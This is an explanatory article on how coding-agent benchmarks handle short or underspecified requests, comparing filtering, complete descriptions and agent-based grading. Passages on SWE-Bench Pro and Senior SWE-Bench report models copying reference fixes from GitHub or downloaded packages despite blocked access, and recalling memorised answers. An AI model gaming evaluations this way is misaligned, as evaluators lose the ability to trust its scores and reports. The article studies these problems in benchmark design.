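Besides in-house names and references to earlier changes, the prompts in Harvest have a few recurring features. Engineers often report that something has broken and ask the agent to find the change that caused it. They ask it to copy a pattern throughout the code. For example, one engineer wanted a new type added wherever a certain kind of type occurs and named an existing type to imitate. Engineers also include chores such as submitting the change and assigning reviewers. Most prompts have at least one of these features.

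A short prompt can specify the result exactly if it names a pattern to copy and the agent finds the example. Tests of the code can't check chores such as picking the right reviewer.

The researchers ran five models three times each on the 132 tasks, and average solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower. Meta's team therefore groups the models into tiers and advises against using these results to choose among the top three. Newer models have since replaced all three.

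The researchers also tested context files, which are notes that engineers write for coding agents about conventions, build tools and common patterns. They tried these files with a basic agent program that had a few tools for searching and editing, and an advanced one that had about three times as many, including tools for navigating the code and looking up internal knowledge.

With the basic program, the notes raised the solve rate by 6.4 points, or about eight tasks. Agents used more suitable test commands, and fewer sessions hit the step limit (four instead of seven). The runs also took about a third longer. With the advanced program, the notes didn't help and may have hurt slightly, apparently because the agent could already find the same information with its tools.

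How much an engineer can leave out of a request therefore depends partly on the agent program that runs the model. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark based on real sessions, also found large differences between agent programs. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 76.9 out of 100 in Claude Code and 85.7 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative, while Claude Fable 5 scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

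### What the filters remove

All of these projects keep only a small part of what people typed.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Tasks kept | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalCodeBench | queries to CodeGeeX | 402 (under 20%) | tests written for the benchmark |
| EDIT-Bench | 2,672 accepted edits | 109 (4%) | tests written for the benchmark |
| Harvest | tens of thousands of merged changes | 132 (under 1%) | existing tests |
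| Trace2Eval | 14,603 coding sessions | 129 (0.9%) | a model with a list of criteria |

Unclear requests are only one reason for the losses, since EDIT-Bench also dropped whole programming languages and Trace2Eval was meant to be small. But the first three projects deliberately removed requests without a definite outcome, and with good reason. If a request allows several results and the tests accept only one, a failure shows nothing about the model. Meta's team also prefers a filter that is too strict to one that is too loose, because Harvest has to renew its tasks regularly and there is no time for people to read each one. Of the 13 prompts sorted wrongly, ten were usable tasks that were thrown out, including one that asked the agent to add some logs. The team acknowledges that the remaining tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than everyday requests.

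Both EDIT-Bench and Harvest also filter requests before anyone judges their clarity. EDIT-Bench starts from edits that users accepted, which excludes the 14.6% of votes in which the user rejected both models' edits. Harvest starts from changes that engineers merged. Requests so unclear that no model could satisfy them were therefore unlikely to enter either pool, just as SWE-chat lacks the sessions whose results developers threw away.

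It isn't clear whether filtering makes the scores too high or too low. EDIT-Bench removed ambiguous requests, which should raise scores, but it also removed trivial edits that most models would get right. Users of the extension accepted at least one of the two edits 85.4% of the time, while the best model passed 64.8% of the final problems. These figures aren't directly comparable, because users had two edits to choose from and may have accepted code with faults they hadn't noticed. Users also chose the left-hand edit far more often than the right-hand one (50.8% against 34.6%), so some probably took the first one that looked fine. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model does what a developer wants.

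NaturalCodeBench's rules would exclude the invented request "export dies on an empty table, fix", because an empty file and a file with only a header are both reasonable results. An EDIT-Bench programmer could also drop it, or write a test that checks only that the export no longer crashes.

The prompt might well stay in Harvest, along with the test that requires the header. It looks like an ordinary bug fix, so the model that sorts the prompts would probably classify it as testable. The test counts as relevant because it runs the export code, and it fails without the developers' change and passes with it. The relevance criteria cover the link between the test and the code, but not whether the prompt mentions what the test checks. In the researchers' sample of 50 prompts that the model had classified as testable, three had no clear expected outcome. At that rate, about eight of the 132 tasks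 would have the same problem, unless a later step removed them.

In RealSWE, most of the loss on bug fixes came from leaving out the desired behaviour. Keeping only requests with definite outcomes removes many of the requests where this omission matters. The remaining requests mostly have gaps that the project can fill, such as what "remove" refers to or which pattern to copy at Meta. They fairly test whether a model uses the context, because the answer is there to find. But they don't test how it handles a gap that nothing in the project fills, when the best response may be to ask the user.

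EDIT-Bench and Harvest also cannot easily check how the filter affects difficulty, because most of the requests they dropped have no tests. Kim and colleagues could run a model on the tasks they had excluded, because those tasks still had tests.

Shi and colleagues avoid the need for a single correct result. They collected 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026 and picked 300 coding sessions that matched the mix of requests in the traffic. A model then helped choose the 129 that best separated strong agents from weak ones. For each task, other agents rebuilt the user's files and software as they were before the session. To check the reconstruction, they replayed the recorded commands and compared the output with the original.

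A judging model then scores the finished work from 0 to 2 on 11 criteria. Accuracy counts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%. Under this scheme, an empty file and a file with a header could both get full marks, so the short request about the export could stay in the benchmark.

This approach makes the grades less certain. The judging model agreed with people 93% of the time on whether work deserved a zero on a given criterion, which is as often as people agreed with each other. On the exact score, it agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other for only some criteria. Some of the rebuilt projects also lacked essential files even after people had checked them, so an agent can fail those tasks however clear the request is.

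## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: the case for complete descriptions

EDIT-Bench and Harvest keep the wording of real requests and leave out those that couldn't be graded. Other benchmark designers give up realistic wording instead. They argue that a task is fair only if its description contains what the tests check, even if that makes it longer than anything a user would type.

According to *Relic* (2026), a benchmark may hide its specific test inputs but not its requirements. If a description asks a program to handle all valid JSON, the tests can use any valid JSON file. But if it asks for JSON and CSV, the tests shouldn't also check a third format. Similarly, if it asks for an error log without specifying the wording, the tests shouldn't accept only one exact message.

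The best argument for the rule is that it makes failures easier to interpret. An agent that leaves out the header after reading the full issue about the empty table has ignored an instruction, whereas an agent given only the short request may have guessed. A resolution rate combines hundreds of these results, so the total doesn't show how much of it reflects guesswork.

### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

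In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left out and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for the issue text and 61.1% for the tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31% of the tasks had both faults. This overlap is unsurprising, because an unexpected check in the tests is often for a requirement missing from the issue text.

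OpenAI says that removing a task on a single vote was probably overzealous. From the roughly 540 tasks left, it chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour. Nobody rewrote the issues to make them clearer, so the benchmark still consists of what people posted on GitHub, except for the posts that seemed to leave out too much.

GPT-4o's score with the best available agent program rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks at every level.

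### Why OpenAI stopped reporting Verified

By February 2026 the best score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the description didn't mention.
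- In 26, the tests checked extra functions that the description didn't ask for.
- The other seven had various other problems.

The pylint issue with the neat headings belongs to the group of 49. A developer could fix the problem from the issue, but the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear there. A working fix that uses another name makes the tests crash. A task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has the other common fault. The original code change fixed three reported problems in one function and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one of the reports.

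OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping Verified was that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the fix or details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recite a task's text and exact fix from its identification number alone.

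This problem gets worse when a description leaves out something the tests check, because the benchmark then measures memory as well as skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. A model that had never seen that version would have had to guess the name.

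The 97% that the best system had reached by September 2026 looks doubtful for the same reason. At that rate it failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty. A good programmer might find the expected answer to some of those, but memorization probably explains many of the passes.

### What SWE-Bench Pro added

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, published it in 2025 with 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its solutions often span several files. Its makers had people write more text for each task rather than only filtering issues. The agent gets a problem statement, a list of requirements for how the program should behave, and an interface section with the names, locations and inputs of new functions. The pylint task would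 have needed only one more line in such a section.

The tasks were hard at first despite the longer text. GPT-5, the best model in *SWE-Bench Pro*, resolved 23.3% of them. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter used the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then examined those tasks. In one, coding agents checked each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could search the project and run its tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that the surrounding code would fill. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI settled on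 "about 30%". Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so the estimate leaves out any faults in them.

OpenAI describes four main kinds of fault. The examples here use the invented export bug.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | the tests call a function named "write_header", which the description doesn't mention | correct code fails |
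| Underspecified description | the text reports only the crash, but the tests require the header row | reasonable code fails |
| Misleading description | the text asks for an empty file, but the tests require the header row | code that follows the text fails |
| Low-coverage tests | the tests check only that the export doesn't crash | incomplete code passes |

Low coverage was the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' in 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves about 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agents, and in most of the remaining tasks the tests and the description don't match in some way.

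Scale AI's own repair of the benchmark gives a more precise count of the incomplete descriptions. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the tasks that automatic audits had flagged, then reviewed the whole set again. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. In 141 of these, the tests required something the description never stated, and in 15 the description contradicted the tests. Together that is 21% of the 731 tasks. In another 22, the text gave away part of the solution. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or test environment, unrelated to wording. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on one person's audit of the whole set, judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of unclear issues or narrow tests.

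One of the faults Dan and colleagues repaired was in a task for Vuls, a program that looks for security holes. The description's instructions were to use a folder's name when an app's own name was missing. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the developers' code removes the ".app" ending, a step that wasn't in the description.

At least one model must have passed some of the broken tasks, since it scored 80.3% on a benchmark where 30% of tasks are broken. Lenient tests, lucky or well-informed guesses, and copying each explain part of this. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the developers' solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up once the researchers blocked access to the site. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that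 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

### Measuring the gap between text and tests

Expert audits are expensive, and OpenAI's covered only tasks that looked suspicious or that models had failed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) automated the search for overly strict tests and ran it on every task in both benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were given each task's description and tests and asked whether the tests would accept every correct fix by competent developers who had read only the description. Each model scored each task from 1 to 4, and a task counted as overspecified if both gave it at least 3.

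By this measure, 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro have tests that are stricter than the task description. In one Django task, a date field crashes when a user enters an enormous year. The issue requires only that the field not crash, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, fails.

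The method caught 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had judged overspecified and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. The rate of wrong flags is probably higher for harder tasks, because at least 90% of the top agents had solved each of the "fine" examples. The two models also couldn't see the project's code, where an agent might find the convention that the test expects.

The 30 best agents on Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. That gap could simply mean that the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 pieces of code that had failed them. This time 61% passed. Some of that code is probably wrong, since looser tests let in more mistakes. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen the tests of tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed code passed. The large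 difference between 61% and 29% still suggests that many agents failed over a detail nobody had told them about. Counting that 61% as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each agent's score, or up to 12 percentage points. Because the gains differ so much, they could reorder agents whose scores are close.

SWE-Bench Pro has these faults despite its long requirement lists, and a larger share of its tasks were flagged than in Verified. One reason may be that its code changes are larger, so its descriptions have more details to cover. Verified had also gone through a screening that removed two thirds of the original tasks.

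Some newer benchmarks try to close the gap by writing the description from the solution. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), an agent drafts a specification from the finished code and adjusts it to match the tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) accepts a specification only if three models from different companies agree that it describes all the public behaviour needed to pass the tests without dictating the program's internals. In their first round of reviews, the models raised 8,539 complaints about missing information. *BOBA* acknowledges that both the writers and the reviewers had seen the hidden tests, so the descriptions aren't independent of the tests.

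### Four versions of the same pull request

A description written from the answer can also reveal it. In *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (March 2026), Sun, Sun and colleagues measured how much the level of detail matters. They took pull requests from two open-source projects, DragonFly and React, and had a model turn each one into four prompts. The agent then had to name the files that needed changing, and they compared its list with the files the developers had changed.

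The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the named files that are right) and recall (the share of the right files that the agent named). It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If an agent names four files and two of them are among the three that the developers changed, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three models in the study.

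| Prompt | What it contains | F1, DragonFly | F1, React |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | little more than the title of the pull request | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Concise | the type of problem and the affected component | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Contextual | also the situation or the way the program fails, without function names | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Guided | also hints about the fix, taken from the pull request | 0.81 | 0.81 |

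The level of detail in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. On DragonFly, Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, scored 0.68 with guided prompts, higher than Opus 4.6 with concise ones. On React, the models named no correct file in 60.2% of cases with minimal prompts and in 3.5% with guided ones.

These scores measure only whether an agent finds the right place in the code. The guided prompts point to likely components and functions, so an agent may do well with them because of the hint rather than because it searched the project skilfully. The study also doesn't show whether the agents would have written working code, since nobody ran any. Sun and colleagues recommend the contextual prompts for benchmarks, because minimal prompts often leave out too much and guided ones leave too little for the agent to find.

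The shorter prompts in this experiment leave out different information from those in RealSWE. RealSWE's large loss came from removing the desired behaviour, which the agent may have no way of finding out. But an agent can find the location of a bug by searching the project, so a description can be complete enough for fair grading without saying where the fix belongs.

### What complete descriptions cost

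Long requirement lists don't always keep to that distinction. In SWE-Bench Pro, one description for Tutanota, an email program, told the agent to update the error handling around a named call inside a named function. Following this instruction shows that an agent can edit code as told, but not that it can work out where to catch the error.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), from researchers at IBM and elsewhere, uses a task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, to show how quickly hints grow as they add detail. The agent must add a function that picks a suitable language setting. A short hint gives only the function's name, its file and its inputs. A full hint in the style of SWE-Bench Pro is thirteen times as long and names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. A programmer who got a one-line request for this feature would have to make those extra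 decisions.

The researchers tried hints of different lengths on 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 10.3% with no hints, 29.4% with names, paths and inputs, and 72.1% when they added descriptions of the behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written these descriptions from the reference solution, imitating the lists in SWE-Bench Pro. The size of the last increase is doubtful, because the same kinds of information in a different layout gave only 27.9% in another part of the study, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with the descriptions than without them. The researchers also ran each version only once per task. The results fit the worry that long descriptions spare the agent some of the work, but don't show how much.

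The worry is that a benchmark with such lists mainly tests whether an agent follows instructions. Users also need it to make sensible choices they didn't think to mention, such as keeping the header row because another part of the program expects it, and they may need this more as agents improve. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks, so the best models can now solve nearly all of them when the instructions are clear. The other systems in that comparison scored between 87.2% and 99.1%, and on the 51 hardest tasks the range was 52.9% to 98.0%, so tasks with complete descriptions still separate weaker models from stronger ones.

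Defenders of complete descriptions reply that a requirement needn't reveal the solution. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro had each description state any behaviour the tests check, but not how the developers' code achieves it. Most of the missing requirements they added were short, such as an exact value or the order of a list. The repaired Tutanota text specifies which error the program should report and leaves the code to the agent. The engineers discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developers wrote their code, because stating those requirements would have given the solution away. To check an edited description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task wrote a solution from the text alone, and it had to pass the hidden tests.

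The rule can be hard to apply because readers may disagree about whether a detail gives away the solution or states a necessary requirement. Engineers rejected 45 of the faults that the automatic audits had reported, and 26 of those were claims that a description gave away the solution.

The IBM study also offers evidence that a task description can be fair with less text than SWE-Bench Pro uses. The study disclosed only names that the solution defines and the tests use, or that the tests define and the solution uses, an average of 1.2 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 58.8% of 131 tasks without any names and 69.5% with these few. Disclosing 17.2 names per task, under a policy modelled on SWE-Bench Pro, raised the rate only to 72.5%. Two weaker models gained more from the longer lists, so the short lists don't remove every difficulty, but some of that extra gain may come from hints about the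 solution.

The best reply from defenders of complete descriptions is that leaving requirements out can test judgement only if the grader accepts every sensible result. The fixed tests that SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro take from a single code change can't do that. When a request allows either an empty file or a header, for example, a hidden test that accepts only the header measures agreement with the developers, and a model that remembers their code will pass most often.

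## CursorBench, FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench: how short requests are graded

Designers of a benchmark with fixed tests must either write long descriptions or accept some unfair failures. In 2026 three companies tried to avoid this choice by keeping the prompts short and changing the grading. CursorBench comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Snorkel AI, a data company, developed Senior SWE-Bench with researchers from Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

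### Where the short prompts come from

Only CursorBench starts from real user requests. Cursor's engineers use their own product, and a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that produced it, so Jain and his team get requests paired with code that an engineer kept. Many tasks come from Cursor's private code, and the team updates the set every few months. Jain calls the descriptions "intentionally short", so the team may have chosen short requests or trimmed longer ones, and some may not be verbatim prompts. The engineers who typed them also build coding agents, so they probably know better than most users what an agent can find out by itself.

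One task is the pasted stack trace with the word "fix". In another, Anthropic reports, the user blames the wrong module, and the team checks whether the agent notices the mistake or pursues the wrong module. An accurate, complete description could not test this, because its writer would already have found the right module.

FrontierCode's prompts come from the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 of them wrote tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. They started from chains of related pull requests or from free-form requests. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the agent also gets the project's rules on testing and style.

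A FrontierCode prompt is therefore what an expert would write to a contributor. The example Lu and colleagues discuss most fully is specific. It asks for a function called LOG_WARNING in a C++ project, gives the function's exact first line and file, and states three things it must do.

Senior SWE-Bench turns pull requests from 12 open-source projects into chat messages. Bug tasks read like a complaint from a colleague, and feature tasks like a note from a product manager. One message of 549 characters, mostly in lower case, reports that a database keeps piling up old data because a service has stopped confirming what it has copied. It names no function or file, but it describes when the fault begins and what still works, and it ends with a rule that the fix must respect. The message resembles real requests more in style than in content, since only 5.4% of the real bug-fix requests in Kim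 and colleagues' sample stated the desired behaviour.

### Google Books in 6,008 characters

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* site compares a 6,008-character description from SWE-Bench Pro with a 639-character chat message to a coding agent. The description contains about 39 code symbols, such as function names and file paths, and the message contains none.

The long text concerns Open Library, an online book catalogue that fills gaps in its records by looking books up on Amazon. The agent must add Google Books as a fallback. The description explains the problem, justifies the work, lists eight requirements and then specifies four functions and two classes. An agent could do without some of this more easily than the rest:

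| Detail in the long description | Could an agent manage without it? |
|---|---|
| One new function is called "stage_from_google_books" | Yes, any name works unless a test calls it |
| The existing Amazon lookup is in a certain file | Yes, a search of the project finds it |
| New source records must be added to the old ones | Probably, since replacing them would lose data |
| If Google returns several books for one number, log a warning and skip them | Perhaps, though taking the first one is tempting |
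| Use Google only if the request sets two particular options | Only if similar code in the project suggests it |

A message nine times shorter can therefore be fair if it states the last two facts in plain words and the tests don't depend on the first. SWE-Bench Pro has to give the function names in its prompts because its tests call those functions.

The Senior SWE-Bench team needed a rule for which unstated details a grader may check. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the project's leader, Henry Ehrenberg, allows three kinds of test:

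- Tests of behaviour that the request asks for.
- Tests of a consistent practice in the project that affects how the program works, such as its existing way of logging users in.
- Tests of a general practice with no defensible alternative, such as splitting up a reply that could contain 20 million items.

Under this rule, a test for the header row in the invented export bug is fair if the request mentions the header, or if the program's other exports consistently write one. Otherwise the empty file must also pass. The rule separates an agent's mistakes from its unlucky guesses, while RealSWE's scores combine them. Someone still has to decide how consistent a practice must be.

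### Agents as graders

An agent grades the work on CursorBench. A grading agent can open the changed project, run commands and compare the result with written criteria, so grading doesn't require knowing in advance which names or files the solution will use.

Suppose the stack trace above the word "fix" comes from the export bug. One solution writes an empty file, another writes a file with a header, and a third catches the error without writing a file. A test that checks only for the crash would pass all three, but a grader that tries to open the exported file could accept the first two and reject the third.

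Agents can also grade work that no test covers. Since its third version, CursorBench has added tasks on understanding code, planning and code review, according to Cursor's changelog. Understanding code was the most common specific purpose in SWE-chat, but Harvest has to leave out such requests because it grades only with tests.

Jain writes that the graders score the tasks reliably, but gives no error rate or comparison with human graders. Shi and colleagues, who also grade real sessions with a model, did publish one.

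### Adapted tests and blocking criteria

FrontierCode combines several kinds of check:

- Tests run the submitted code and check its behaviour. If the agent chose other names or wording than the reference solution, a tool called mutagent has a model edit the tests, or sometimes the submitted code, until the two fit together.
- Commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
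- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. They must fail there, since a test that passes on broken code hasn't captured the bug.
- Scope checks limit which files the agent may change and how much.
- A model reads the change and judges its quality against the maintainer's instructions.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers if failing them would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets. Suppose the blockers are together worth 70 points, and two style criteria are worth 20 and 10. A solution that misses only the 10-point criterion scores 90.

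Adapted tests would help with the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests call a function by a name that the issue never mentions. The model adapting the tests could replace that name with the one the agent chose, but it might also change too much. In the export case, it can change which function the test calls, but if the header is required, it must keep the check for "Name,Date". If it loosened that check too, a solution without the header would pass.

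The LOG_WARNING task shows that criteria written by a person can be as strict as fixed tests. The agent must add a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text as with the reference solution, but Claude's solution fails because a blocker requires all the lines to go through the function. Lu and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, since only the first line would end up in a file if someone later redirected warnings there. But the prompt doesn't mention long warnings, and not every maintainer would reject the change over those extra lines.

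To catch unfair criteria, each task's author tries to write a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author also acts as a lazy programmer and tries to get bad code accepted. These checks directly test for the problem that short prompts create, but an author who knows the reference solution may not think of everything a stranger would try.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) goes further than the first version in grading unstated requirements. It adds criteria for "thoroughness", which cover conditions that an agent should infer from the request and the code. If the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, the agent should fix both. In the invented case, that might mean repairing the spreadsheet export along with the CSV export. This is in tension with the scope checks, which penalise an agent for changing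 more than it should. Many users would want the second repair and some would be annoyed by it, so the score depends on what each maintainer considered in scope.

### Two folder names for one feature

Senior SWE-Bench grades its feature tasks partly with a validation agent, which writes new tests for each solution:

1. An expert writes a recipe that describes what to check without prescribing names or file formats.
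2. The agent under test gets only the short message and writes its code.
3. The validation agent reads the recipe and the submitted code, and writes test scripts that fit that code.
4. Another model reviews the scripts and can send them back for changes.
5. The scripts run on several inputs with no model involved, and each case passes or fails.

One task concerns Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks. Harbor's tasks used to have one instruction and one check at the end, and a new feature allows several steps, each with its own instruction and check. Harbor's developers made the program look for a folder called "steps", but the name "phases" would have worked just as well.

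Suppose one agent names a folder "steps" and another names it "phases". For each solution, the validation agent writes a script that creates a small two-step task in the folder that solution uses. The script runs the task and checks that the steps happen in order and that their scores combine correctly, for instance that scores of 1 and 0 average to 0.5. Both solutions pass, while a test written in advance around "steps" would fail the second. The script would still fail the second solution if it ran its steps in the wrong order.

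Ordinary tests check that the old single-step tasks still work, because that behaviour is already known. In the results Snorkel AI lists for its public tasks, no attempt at this benchmark task succeeded on both correctness and code quality.

A folder name is an easy case because nobody cares about it. Harbor's developers also decided that a step gets a zero if it fails to report an expected score. Other developers might have reported an error instead. Under Snorkel's rule, a test may require the zero only if the message or the existing code indicates it.

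Before using a task, Snorkel runs the validation agent three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty one, and rejects the task unless the reference passes every time and the empty solution never does. Three runs are a fairly weak check, because an agent that wrongly failed the reference solution 10% of the time would still pass it in all three runs with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. A single reference solution also can't show how the agent treats unusual solutions, so Snorkel tries several. The overhead is small, with a median of 11% more time and 6% more spending on tokens.

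The recipes matter. Ehrenberg's team first expected a strong coding agent to write good tests from a single prompt, but the agent made many kinds of mistakes. EDIT-Bench had a similar problem when its fully automatic tests failed every model.

### Current scores

The three benchmarks define their scores differently, so a model's numbers can't be compared across the table. CursorBench reports a correctness score, and FrontierCode reports the weighted score with zeros for failed blockers. For Senior SWE-Bench, one column gives the share of solutions that are correct, and the last column gives the share that also pass the benchmark's code quality checks. Each model appears at its best listed setting.

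| Model | CursorBench 4.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Senior SWE-Bench, correct | Senior SWE-Bench, correct and good quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.1% | 45.5% | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 42.8% | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.5% | 26.3% | 56.4% | 27.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 48.6% | 28.6% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not listed | 19.3% | 44.0% | 22.7% |
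| Kimi K3 | not listed | 17.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |

At the start of December 2026, Gemini 4 Neon led CursorBench with 65.4%, at an average cost of $10.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.3% at its highest setting and cost $48.11. Fable 5.2 has since passed Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, scoring 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

FrontierCode 2.0 and Senior SWE-Bench rank the six models almost identically by final score, with only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon changing places. The two companies wrote their tasks and built their graders separately, so the order is unlikely to result from a quirk of either grader. Small gaps still mean little, because on 100 tasks a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, twice the gap between the top two models on Senior SWE-Bench.

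### Do short prompts separate models better?

Jain argues that CursorBench separates strong models that public benchmarks rank together. He reports that a small model such as Claude Haiku matched or beat GPT-5 on some public tests. Cognition makes the same argument for FrontierCode 2.0, where the scores of the eight models it compares span 27.8 points, up from 10.7 on version 1.1.

However, Cognition changed several things at once, any of which could widen the gaps. Reference solutions in 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in 1.1, the projects are 25% larger, and there are 43% more blocking criteria.

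Cognition's own figures also show that difficult tasks with detailed instructions, such as those in Terminal-Bench 4, can separate models even more than FrontierCode 1.1 does. In one Terminal-Bench 4 task, the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, and the instructions state that the hidden check requires it to be 5,000 times faster. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models, which score from 42.0% to 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 and from 7.6% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.

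Wide gaps between models' scores are useful only if users see the same differences. Cursor tracks several signals of how its agent performs for real users, covering the quality of its output and how people interact with it. Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking matches these signals more closely than public benchmarks do. This is the most relevant evidence from any of the three companies because it concerns people's actual work, but Cursor chose the signals and describes them only in general terms. The closer match may also be due more to the kind of task than to the wording, since CursorBench tasks come from the same product whose users supply the signals.

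### The two meanings of 81%

Cognition's post describes its best-known figure for grading accuracy, 81%, in two different ways. At the top, Lu and colleagues write that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. A false positive is wrong code that the grader accepts. Further down, they write that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. Their definition of misclassification also includes false negatives, which are correct solutions that the grader rejects.

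The difference matters because short prompts mainly increase the risk of false negatives. The less a prompt specifies, the more correct solutions there are that the grader wasn't written to handle. A lower false positive rate alone wouldn't show that adapted tests accept those solutions.

In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong and 100 correct solutions, an older benchmark accepts 21 of the wrong ones and rejects 20 of the correct ones, for a total of 41 errors. A new benchmark accepts 4 wrong solutions (81% fewer) but rejects 30 correct ones, for a total of 34 errors (17% fewer). The new benchmark is less fair to agents because it rejects more correct solutions.

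Lu and colleagues base the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts, but they don't report the underlying rates or how they decided which solutions were correct. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI later judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. The 81% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that FrontierCode accepts less bad code than SWE-Bench Pro did, but weak evidence about how it grades good code that looks different.

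### Private tasks and interested judges

Cursor and Cognition keep their tasks private so that models can't learn the answers. Snorkel publishes half of its 100 tasks, and *Senior SWE-Bench (v2026.06)* (Ehrenberg, 2026) includes the commands to run them. If a model does much better on the public half than on the private half, it has probably seen the answers.

Publishing tasks makes cheating easier. Snorkel AI blocked access to GitHub during its runs, but agents could still install published packages, so an agent might download a project's finished version and copy the solution. At launch, Snorkel removed 26 tasks from one system's score after detecting this sort of behaviour.

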